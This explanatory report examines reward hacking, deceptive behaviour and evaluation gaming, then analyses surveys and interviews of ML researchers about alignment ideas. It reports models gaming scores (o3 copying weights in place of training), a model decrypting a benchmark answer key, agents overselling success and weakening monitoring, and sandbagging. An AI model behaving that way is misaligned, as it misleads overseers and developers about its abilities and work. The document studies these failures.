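# How Well Machine Learning Practitioners Understand Reward Hacking, Deceptive Behaviour and Evaluation Gaming

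## What are these failures, and what would it mean to understand them?

Reward hacking, deceptive behaviour and evaluation gaming are three ways an AI system can look better than it is. All three arise because developers can rarely measure what they want from a system directly. Instead, they train and test it on things they can count, such as user ratings, programs that pass their tests and answers that match a key. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes every such score as a lossy compression of what people care about, in which a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same mark. A rising score therefore doesn't guarantee that the system is getting better at the task.

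Practitioners here are the people who research, train, evaluate or build products on these models. They choose the scores, read the results and decide what to release, so how well they understand the failures matters in practice. Assessing their understanding requires definitions precise enough that someone could get them wrong.

### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means scoring highly on the proxy in a way the designers did not intend. In the classic case, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

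METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents a newer case. METR, an organisation that tests new models independently, asked OpenAI's o3 model to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further). According to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, a shorter running time earns a better score, but the score counts only if the finished model's weights (its learned numbers) are within a set distance of a reference model's. The designers wanted faster training, but a script that copies the right weights into place and trains nothing also satisfies the rule. o3 hacked the score in every run METR generated on this task, compared with 0.7% of runs across HCAST, another METR task suite. This may be partly because o3 could read the whole scoring function here. In a later replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*,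 o3's messages included the remark "Real training is unnecessary for scoring", and a second language model, used as a judge, classified all ten runs as hacks.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal condition. Call a model's way of choosing its outputs a policy, and write J for the average reward a policy earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, with

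$$J_{\text{proxy}}(B) > J_{\text{proxy}}(A) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(B) < J_{\text{true}}(A).$$

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Its example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the proxy gives reward for the attic and bedroom only, no choice of rooms can score higher than another and be worse for the owner, so the proxy is safe to optimise, though incomplete. If it gives reward for the attic alone, a robot that cleans only the attic scores higher than one that cleans the bedroom and kitchen, and the owner is worse off.

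Unhackable proxies are rare. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the central theorem that, if the set of policies allows small adjustments in every direction, the only unhackable proxies are constant ones and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Other unhackable proxies exist when the set of policies is finite, as in the robot's house. A practitioner who answers "yes" to "could this reward be hacked?" will therefore nearly always be right, so a correct answer is very little evidence of understanding. It is much harder to predict whether training will actually lead from A to B.

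Some researchers find this condition too strict because it counts any possible loss, however small or unlikely. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict version, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. In this version, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if optimising it fully yields less true reward than the reference policy does.

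### A toy example

Suppose a training process rewards a coding model whenever its program passes the tests. Honest solutions pass 60% of the time. Cheating solutions, written only to satisfy the tests, say by returning the expected output for each listed input, pass 95% of the time. At the start, 1% of the model's attempts are cheating solutions.

Suppose each round of training reweights the two behaviours in proportion to reward, so that a behaviour's new share is its old share times its average reward, divided by the average reward over all attempts. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves that this is the exact update for one family of reinforcement learning algorithms, in the idealised case where the model can represent any policy. Both shares are divided by the same overall average, so it cancels in the ratio of cheating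 to honest behaviour. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of cheating by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. The odds start at 1 to 99 and are about even after ten rounds, since 1.58 to the tenth power is about 99.

If honest programs that pass really work, and cheating programs never do, the run looks like this:

| Round | Cheating attempts | Attempts that pass the tests | Attempts that really work |
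|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60% | 59% |
| 5 | 9% | 63% | 55% |
| 10 | 50% | 78% | 30% |
| 15 | 91% | 92% | 5% |
| 20 | 99% | 95% | 1% |

Any two rows meet the condition of Skalse and colleagues. An engineer who watches only the pass rate sees twenty rounds of steady progress.

Real training differs from this arithmetic in several ways, one of which is that honest programming improves. If honest solutions passed 90% of the time, the odds of a hack would grow by a factor of only 0.95/0.90 a round, and the same 1% habit would need about 85 rounds to reach half. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a general condition for models that learn from automated checks. Reward rises while correctness falls when the shift of accepted answers toward hacks removes more correctness than the rising acceptance rate adds. In the toy example, acceptance rises from 60% to 95%, but the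 loss exceeds the gain in every round because honest attempts become rarer while their pass rate stays fixed.

Many language models learn through GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a company that trains openly released models, derives how a behaviour spreads under GRPO. The logarithm of the behaviour's odds grows in proportion to its reward advantage times π(1−π), where π is its current share of answers. This product is about 0.01 when the share is 1% and 0.25 when it is 50%, so for the same reward advantage, the growth rate is some 25 times higher once half the answers show the behaviour. A rare behaviour can therefore grow slowly for a long time and then spread quickly. The approach has some empirical support. A companion equation for reward, with one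 constant fitted on a single run, gave predictions that correlated at 0.79 with the gains in 318 runs.

Whether training reinforces a hack also depends on chance. If a model hacks in 1% of its answers, a group of sixteen answers will contain no hacks about 85% of the time, and training cannot reinforce an answer that never occurs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and recorded the step at which half the attempts were hacks. The starting rate of hacking did not determine when a model reached this point. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it, and repeated runs with the same setup reached it at different steps. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem also affected the timing.

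The toy follows a single trait, whereas training reweights everything in an answer at once. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) showed that the average level of any trait changes by its covariance with the reweighting, which biologists call the Price equation. A trait that isn't rewarded itself can spread because it tends to occur in answers that are. The paper tested this on a small model that solved arithmetic problems with a user's suggested answer attached. The reward depended only on correctness, but the equation still closely tracked how strongly wrong suggestions swayed the model over training.

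Finally, the toy example leaves out reasoning. Older systems found hacks through random exploration, but *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes how recent frontier models often reason about how they are being graded and choose the exploit on purpose. Such a model can hack on its first attempt, without training first having to amplify a small habit.

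### Deceptive behaviour

A model behaves deceptively when it systematically creates false beliefs in users, developers or overseers, for example about its actions, abilities or aims. Coding agents are a clear example. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions for false claims of success, which it called overselling, and for attempts to weaken monitoring or review. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that Transluce found high rates of both and rated nearly 2% of the transcripts as flagrant or highly consequential.

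Deception differs from plain error in being systematic. A model that invents a citation because it has no access to the real one has made a mistake, even if the reader is impressed. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) offers three tests for telling the two apart without guessing at intentions: whether the false statement becomes more likely when it benefits the model, whether it recurs in similar situations, and whether it changes what the listener believes and does, in a way that a controlled experiment could confirm. For an agent that oversells its work, one would check whether it claims "all tests pass" more often when the user cannot easily look, whether it does so again on similar tasks, and whether users then accept broken code. A single false report is not enough to answer any of these questions, and a practitioner who treats every wrong answer as a lie, or every lie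 as a bug, has misunderstood the concept.

Their formal definition is functional. A signal is deceptive if it leads a receiver to a belief that conflicts with the model's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits the model. This definition still depends on some psychology, because a tester needs an account of what the model believes and what counts as a benefit to it. Some philosophers hold that deception also requires an intention to mislead, and some researchers look for that intention in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Chen and colleagues are uncertain whether such text reveals a genuine intention. Two well-informed practitioners can therefore agree on every fact of a case but disagree on whether to call it deception, so a study that marks their answers right or wrong has to state its definition first.

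Deception and reward hacking often occur together, but they can occur separately. An agent that hard-codes the expected outputs and tells its user has hacked its reward without deceiving anyone. If it presents the result as a working program, it has also deceived the user. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is also deceptive because it gives overseers a false belief about the model's ability.

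### Evaluation gaming

Evaluation gaming occurs when a test score overstates real ability or good conduct. In the o3 case, reward hacking is how the model got its fast times, and evaluation gaming is the misleading result if someone takes those times at face value.

In a clearer case, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that a model must answer by searching the web. The model began with ordinary searches, then suspected from the odd structure of a question that it was being tested, and worked out which test it was. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that the model then found the encryption method and the password in public source code and wrote a program to unlock the answers. Its web tool could not open the encrypted file, so the model found another copy and decrypted all 1,266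 answers.

The episode was dramatic but had little effect on the score. According to Rogero, Anthropic documented two successful and sixteen failed attempts to recover answer keys. In the system card, the document released with the model, Anthropic lowered its best single-agent result from 83.97% to 83.73% after an improved detector flagged three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. In a multi-agent configuration, the detector flagged eleven answers, and the model still solved eight of those problems when Anthropic reran them with the leaks blocked. The incident list containing OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes the episode as undermining the integrity of AI evaluation. Despite the small change in the score, that is fair as a warning about the testing method.

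In that episode the model did the gaming, but developers can also inflate a score themselves by training on the test questions, or by trying fifty versions and reporting the luckiest result. They can also do it by accident, if they carelessly download web pages that contain test questions or answers and train on them. The presence of this material in training data is called contamination. It is harder for outsiders to detect than a model fetching an answer key, because the fetching shows up in a transcript, while the evidence of contamination is in training data that outsiders usually cannot inspect. Scores for good conduct can also be misleading because of evaluation awareness, which means that a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better.

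### Five levels of understanding

Practitioners can understand reward hacking in several ways, which call for different kinds of study, so there is no single answer to whether they understand it. The toy example helps to tell these ways apart.

| Level | What the practitioner can do | Studies that can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Having heard the term | Report that "reward hacking" is familiar | Questionnaires |
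| Explaining it | Say why the pass rate can rise while fewer programs work | Open-ended questions, interviews, examinations |
| Recognising a case | Pick the cheating programs out of a mixed pile | Tasks whose correct answers the researchers know |
| Predicting when it will occur | Say before training that the 1% habit will spread, and roughly how fast | Forecasts that researchers compare with later runs |
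| Acting on it | Hide the tests, audit a sample of programs or change the reward | Observation of people at work, code, company records |

Familiarity is the level of understanding that takes the least effort to measure, but it is also the easiest to overestimate or underestimate. Some people claim to know terms they do not, so a careful questionnaire includes an invented term to see how many people tick it. Others know the concept by another name. Wang and colleagues list reward gaming, reward overoptimization, specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and reward tampering as synonyms of reward hacking or closely related terms. An engineer who learned the idea as Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure) might truthfully say they had not heard of reward hacking.

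Whether practitioners recognise a hack depends on what they get to see. Moya and colleagues proved that the full record of a training run on automated checks, with every prompt, answer and verdict, has the same statistical distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some of them are hacks. Telling the two cases apart requires independent knowledge of which answers are right. A fair test of recognition must therefore show people the programs and tell them enough about the task to judge. A poor result from someone who saw only pass rates would not show that they can't recognise hacks. Even specialists can be slow to find a problem when no evaluation score drops. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case, in which the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often across several versions. The company eventually traced the habit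 to small incentives in training.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator whose forecasts can serve as a benchmark for people's predictions. They fitted it on ten runs of a small model and used it to forecast when a larger model would start hacking under training recipes the simulator had not been fitted on. Its median error was 11.3%, compared with an error of 23.5% when five real runs of the same recipe were used to forecast further runs. Deng and colleagues also write that many researchers have a gut feeling that more attempts per problem make hacking start sooner. Their experiments supported this, but the paper contains no survey, so the claim that many researchers share the feeling is only an impression.

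Action is the best documented part of understanding, though the records can be hard to interpret. Reflection's engineers first trained their model to express confidence with a five-grade reward, from confidently correct down to plainly wrong. The judge inferred confidence from wording, and the model learned to exploit this, so the engineers switched to three grades. In an early attempt to train for conversational quality in the same project, performance peaked and then collapsed as the model exploited its reward model. The team now collects fresh human ratings every two weeks as its main defence. The engineers recognised these hacks and acted on them, but evidently hadn't predicted them well enough to prevent them. A company report cannot show how many of the company's staff could have done the same.

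The levels also don't form a strict sequence. A practitioner may quickly fix a loophole in a scoring script without ever having met the term, or be able to recite the formal condition and still monitor the wrong graph.

### The practitioners

Four groups matter here, and their work exposes them to different parts of the problem.

Academic researchers mostly study small models and publish what they find. Soubki and colleagues, at Cambridge, trained a half-billion-parameter model for a hundred updates per run. Staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, work at a scale closer to Reflection's project, which produced over 100 million attempts in four weeks on some 10,500 processors. These staff can see hacks that no university could afford to produce, but much of what they see stays inside the company. Some researchers work in both settings. Deng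 did the work on SimHack at Google Research while affiliated with the University of Illinois.

Downstream developers build products on models that someone else trained. They usually can't see the reward used in training, and they encounter the failures when they use the model, for example when an agent reports that a broken feature works. Evaluation builders, such as METR, write the tasks and scoring rules, so the loophole a model finds is often one they left.

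The evidence on the groups is uneven because some are easier to survey than others. Academics are easy to reach because they put their names and email addresses on papers. Frontier-lab staff are few, and many have signed confidentiality agreements. Nobody has a complete list of downstream developers to sample from.

### Reading a survey

A survey's response rate is the share of the people invited who answered. A low rate is a warning sign because those who answer may differ from those who do not, and the resulting error is called non-response bias. For example, a survey might invite 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 can explain reward hacking. If 30% of those 300 reply because the topic interests them, and only 10% of the other 700 reply, the survey gets 90 replies from the first group and 70 from the second. The response rate is 16%, and the survey finds that 56% of researchers can explain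 reward hacking, when the true figure is 30%. Inviting ten times as many people would shrink the margin of error but not correct the estimate. If both groups had replied at 16%, the low response rate would have done no harm. A low response rate biases the result when people's reasons for replying are related to their answers, which is very plausible for questions about AI risk.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how the researcher asks the question. An engineer who has seen reward hacking but doesn't know the term may answer no to "Are you familiar with reward hacking?" and yes to "Have you ever seen a model pass its tests without doing the task?" More people will say they recognise the term if the questionnaire defines it first, because some will have just learned it from the definition.

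## Have machine learning researchers heard of the main alignment ideas, and do the arguments persuade them?

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue what people want. Reward hacking and deceptive behaviour are both failures of alignment, and specialists in the problem have their own terms and arguments for how such failures could become dangerous in more capable systems. Most surveys of the wider field ask researchers to predict the future of AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked instead how many of the specialists' ideas they had come across. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

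Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 answers, a response rate of about 10%. Respondents first rated how well they knew eight terms on a five-point scale: "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". They then rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again.

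### Which terms researchers knew

Four of the terms came from ordinary machine learning and four from alignment research. The alignment problem itself is the broadest of the alignment terms. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. An AI that runs a factory and an AI that proves theorems can both do more with extra computing power, and neither can finish its task if it is switched off. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that an AI should aim for what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and had more time to reflect.

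| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it: all respondents | Academics only |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 80% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 63% |
| Alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | 41% | 44% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 0% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |

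According to the results section of Field's survey, 21% of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" it, but the share who had heard of it was more than 37%. That is because 37% knew at least a little about it, and the other 63% included some who had heard of it but knew no more than that. The shares who knew other terms well or fairly well were 47% for the alignment problem, 23% for scalable oversight and 8% for coherent extrapolated volition.

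The machine learning terms are a useful control because they show how respondents can know an idea without knowing its name. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Most people who train models do this, yet 43% of respondents had at most heard of the term. Some may also know the idea of instrumental convergence but not the term. Later in the survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to the instrumental convergence thesis. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of them agreed with this prediction while knowing little or nothing about the term.

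Familiarity also depends on how broadly the term is defined. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The survey described AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following the operator's intentions, and asked how familiar respondents were with it. Only 3% answered "not familiar at all", and 15% were "very familiar". Someone who stops image classifiers from failing in fog could truthfully claim to have worked on AI safety in this sense without ever having heard of scalable oversight.

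Field did not ask about reward hacking, deceptive behaviour or evaluation gaming by name. The closest term he asked about was scalable oversight, because hacks are hardest to catch in work that a model's supervisors cannot check. His percentages are therefore evidence of how familiar researchers are with a particular set of terms, and do not measure the share who understand these failures.

### Who answered

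Field sent most of his invitations to NeurIPS authors. He also invited about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and alumni of ERA, the Cambridge AI safety fellowship that funded his study. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the ERA group. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

The occupation figures appear to cover fewer people than the headline 111. Field reports 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% other. Most of these percentages don't match any whole number of people out of 111, but all four match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86. So 86 people probably answered the occupation question, which would fit Field's remark that 87 respondents reached the last third of the survey. His group averages for the nine statements also fit 14 industry respondents and 7 safety researchers.

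The count of 14 industry respondents is inferred from rounded figures. In a group that small, one respondent changes a percentage by about seven points, and the margin of error on a 50% result is about 26 points either way. The survey is reasonable evidence about academics who publish at NeurIPS, but very weak evidence about product engineers or frontier-lab staff.

### Tools and agents

The nine statements came from objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

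| Statement, abridged | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
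| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents who expected AIs to remain tools also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. They also wanted AGI sooner. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. He contrasts it with the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent, whose holders expected self-preservation drives to emerge and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

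The tool view is coherent if one accepts its premise. A system without goals has no reason to resist being switched off, and a catastrophe is hard to imagine if people can always switch it off. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about whether advanced AI will have goals of its own. But the clusters are loose. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many respondents must have held a mixture of views. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% agreed with both. A researcher could consistently do so by, for example, thinking a 99% chance of doom absurd but believing that even a 2% chance would make the problem well worth working on.

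### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises and, if so, that teaching researchers the main concepts should make them more concerned. His main evidence is a correlation of −0.23 between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% expected AIs to remain tools, compared with 41% of those who did not know it.

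Field calls the link strong in his conclusion, but with a correlation of −0.23, familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. With 111 respondents, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.05 to −0.40. Some of the percentages also depend on very few people. About 23 respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, so the 29% who expected tools were about seven people. Two or three more such answers would have eliminated the gap. The gap for scalable oversight is harder to attribute to chance.

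Even the weak correlation could come largely from the safety researchers, who know the terms because of their jobs and are far more worried than everyone else. Suppose that familiarity and opinion were completely unrelated among all the other respondents. The pooled sample would still show a correlation of

$$r = \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta_F\,\Delta_O}{\sigma_F\,\sigma_O}$$

where p is the safety researchers' share of the sample, Δ is the gap between their average and everyone else's, σ is the standard deviation in the whole sample, and F and O stand for familiarity and opinion. Field's figures give an opinion gap of about −1.67 points and a standard deviation of 1.19. Suppose also that the safety researchers scored 2.4 points higher on familiarity, on a scale from 0 to 4 with a standard deviation of 1.3, which is a guess that fits his percentages. With 7 safety researchers out of 111, the correlation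 comes to −0.15. Seven people, mostly from one fellowship, could thus produce about two-thirds of the effect. A correlation among academics alone would be more informative than the pooled one.

The rest of the link could exist because researchers' opinions determine what they know, rather than the other way round. A researcher who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to read about how such a system might resist shutdown, while a worried one will probably look it up.

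Self-selection could make the link between knowledge and concern look stronger or weaker than it is. Some researchers have read the alignment literature and rejected it. If they are tired of the subject and delete the invitation, the well-informed respondents will mostly be worried, and the survey will overstate the link. If they are keen to argue back, they will be over-represented, and the survey will understate it.

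The choice of alignment terms is also a problem, because Field took them from reviews of the AI safety literature. Knowing the term "coherent extrapolated volition" may partly reflect what a researcher reads and whom they talk to. A fairer test would use an idea that both worried and unworried researchers encounter at work, such as reward hacking.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) notes that scientists and policymakers have often blamed public mistrust of a technology on ignorance, and that social research has found this explanation flawed. Field's hypothesis has the same form, with machine learning researchers in place of the public, which is another reason to be suspicious of it.

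Field's survey randomly assigned participants one of four texts to read, and this was the only part of the survey that could show cause and effect. One text, by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarised the case for worrying about alignment. Another was Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies in general, and a third was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The control was a WIRED article on preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern after the reading, but the change was not statistically significant, and the texts' effects did not clearly differ.

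The null result is hard to interpret because only 87 respondents continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. A comparison of two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which would be a large effect for an excerpt that takes less than five minutes to read. The experiment is some evidence against a big immediate effect, but it does not show what a semester's course would do.

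Researchers may also understand an argument but distrust arguments of that kind. One of Field's respondents complained that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and another that it offered drama instead of evidence. Vael Gates and Collin Burns found similar reactions in a pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, in which 28 randomly chosen conference authors rated introductions to AI safety. The participants preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers. They often criticised texts as philosophical, speculative or focused on fear, and they wanted empirical evidence. Russell's essay, the best received of Field's four texts, ranked only fifth in Gates and Burns's study.

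If this explanation is right, more familiarity with the same arguments will change few minds, but experiments might persuade many researchers. The pilot is ambiguous evidence for it, though. The favourite text was a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and as one commenter pointed out, the series barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk. The researchers may have liked it because they had to accept less to agree with it.

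### Explaining the arguments first

Explaining the arguments and then asking people what they think is a better way to find out whether unfamiliarity causes scepticism. Gates did this in February and March 2022, in conversations of 40 to 60 minutes with 97 AI researchers, and published the results as *Interviews*. Gates selected 92 of the researchers at random from those who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. About two-thirds worked only in academia, and PhD students were the largest group. The invitations offered payment and did not mention AI safety, which should have reduced the bias towards people already interested in it. But Gates later recalled that fewer than 5% of those invited usually replied, and thought this favoured sociable people with time to spare.

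Before the interviews, 76% of participants had heard of AI safety and 41% of AI alignment. Gates then presented two arguments. The alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. To illustrate this problem, which is essentially a general form of reward hacking, Gates described an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects, and pointed out that such wishes are hard to turn into a mathematical objective.

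The argument from instrumental incentives was that such systems will have reasons to stop people from shutting them down or limiting them. In the example, the AI chief executive needs human approval for its plans, so it gives its overseers a one-page memo that leaves out some of the information. That would be deceptive behaviour, so the interviews are more relevant to these failures than Field's questionnaire, even though Gates did not ask about the failures by name.

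Participants were divided. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 95 who discussed the alignment argument called it valid, and 55 of the 91 who discussed the instrumental incentives argument called that one valid. These counts are generous because they include people who also called the argument invalid. Fifty-eight people called the alignment argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. Many of these researchers seem to have been working out a view as they talked, which a single questionnaire answer would not have shown.

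Of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment before. By these counts, a little over half of the people new to the term accepted the argument, compared with a little over 60% of those who already knew the term. A gap of this size could easily be chance. More than a third of those who had heard of alignment never called the argument valid. Unfamiliarity was evidently not what held them back, though people who have heard the term may still know little about the subject.

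In a later analysis, *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, which also drew on an AI Impacts survey, Gates describes the link between prior familiarity and agreement as weak but fairly robust. Beliefs about the future of AI mattered more. Gates found that thinking AGI will happen is approximately a prerequisite for concern about AI risk. This helps to explain why some researchers know the arguments well but aren't worried, since someone who thinks AGI will never exist can accept the rest of the argument without being concerned.

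Experience with reward functions may also affect whether researchers accept the alignment argument. About 30% of the reinforcement learning researchers rejected it, compared with 57% of the computer vision researchers, with about 20 people in each group. The two groups were much closer on the instrumental incentives argument, which 42% and 47% rejected. Reinforcement learning researchers write rewards and watch what agents do with them, which may make the alignment argument easier for them to believe. This explanation is a guess, and Gates warns that the comparisons between fields are too messy to trust.

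Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a rank correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. Those who rejected the arguments also had a lower average h-index, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it. Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the results will be flukes.

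An hour-long interview seems to have had more effect than five minutes of reading. When Gates wrote to 86 of the participants five or six months later, 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. Nearly all of those who did something new had never heard of alignment before the interview, which is the best evidence in either study that lack of exposure was holding some researchers back.

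But there was no control group, and the participants were answering yes-or-no questions from the person who had interviewed them. A lasting effect also need not mean more concern, since people who had rejected the alignment argument were more likely to report one than people who had accepted it. Arkose, an organisation that tried to bring experienced machine learning professionals into safety research, held calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. The response was even more favourable, with 78% saying that the first call had accelerated their involvement. However, people who agree to such a call are probably already interested, so this figure cannot be generalised to the whole field.

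The interview coding also has weaknesses. Gates did not ask everyone every question, and sometimes skipped one to avoid frustrating a sceptical participant. An assistant who knew the purpose of the study did most of the transcript labelling, and nobody checked all the labels. The broad split between agreement and disagreement is probably sound, but differences of a few people between categories are not very reliable.

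### The sceptics' objections

The participants who rejected the arguments mostly gave reasons that a well-informed person could hold. Some evidence bearing on several of those reasons has appeared since early 2022, when the most capable system Gates could use as an example was GPT-3, a text generator that few people used for real work.

A common objection was that developers will solve alignment in the ordinary course of building AI. There is a good commercial argument for this. A coding assistant that fakes its results won't sell for long, so companies have to fix cheating whether or not they care about distant risks. They also test their systems before release and should catch failures while they are still small.

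Later events only partly support this objection. Companies do fix problems they notice, as when Reflection replaced a confidence reward that its model had learned to exploit. But o3 still hacked METR's fine-tuning task in every run, despite three years of commercial development after the interviews. Testing has also proved less dependable than the objection assumes. OpenAI's goblins spread through several model versions before the company traced their cause, and Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test it was taking. In the Opus case, though, Anthropic found the problem and corrected the score, as the sceptics would expect of a competent developer.

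Other participants thought that designers would not write an objective that causes these problems. On this view, an engineer can train a useful coding assistant without capturing all of human values, and can add a constraint whenever a problem appears. METR's task is a fair test of this view because it had a constraint, but o3 could satisfy that constraint by copying weights. Skalse and colleagues also proved that unhackable proxies are very rare, so designers are unlikely to find one by being careful. Both results are evidence against the claim that careful designers will avoid flawed rewards. They don't show that the flaws are dangerous, which is the other half of Gates's argument, because a fast script that trains nothing is not a catastrophe.

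The objection that alignment need not be perfect is strongest here. Schools get useful results from exams, and companies from sales targets, even though everyone knows these measures are flawed. The harm a flawed measure does depends on how hard someone optimises it. In the earlier toy example, the share of programs that work barely falls in the first five rounds of training, which a company might not mind, but after twenty rounds almost none work. The objection is sound as long as somebody notices the decline and stops in time, which requires measuring something other than the pass rate.

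Some participants pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. Employees mislead managers and companies game their regulators, and society copes through audits, courts and competition. The same institutions might be enough for AI systems. Experiments on a single model can't settle this, because it depends on whether those institutions would still work if thousands of workers were copies of one model and produced more than any auditor could read. This remains largely untested.

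Participants mainly objected to the instrumental incentives argument by saying that nobody would design a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) that creates such incentives, and that people or other AI systems would be watching. One of Field's respondents wrote that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". A more careful version of this point is that training rewards a model for a task, and the episode ends when the task does. Nothing that happens afterwards affects the score, so it is unclear why training would produce a wish to survive.

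Gates's memo example avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't require a survival instinct. An overseer who stops a plan halfway prevents it from succeeding, so hiding information can help an agent complete a single task. Transluce found evidence of this short-term behaviour in real coding sessions, where agents tried to weaken monitoring, which many of the participants were relying on. Getting round a reviewer to finish a job is very different from seeking power or preserving oneself from one task to the next, so a sceptic can accept the transcripts and still doubt the larger claim.

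The belief that AGI will never come, or is too distant to matter, has held up worst. In 2022, 22% of Gates's participants thought humanity would never build it, most often because they could not see how the progress of the time would lead to it. Only about a third of those who did expect it thought it would arrive within 50 years. AI has advanced so quickly since then that these answers are a poor guide to what the same people would say now. Agreement with the alignment arguments depended heavily on this belief, so the share of researchers who accept them may have changed too.

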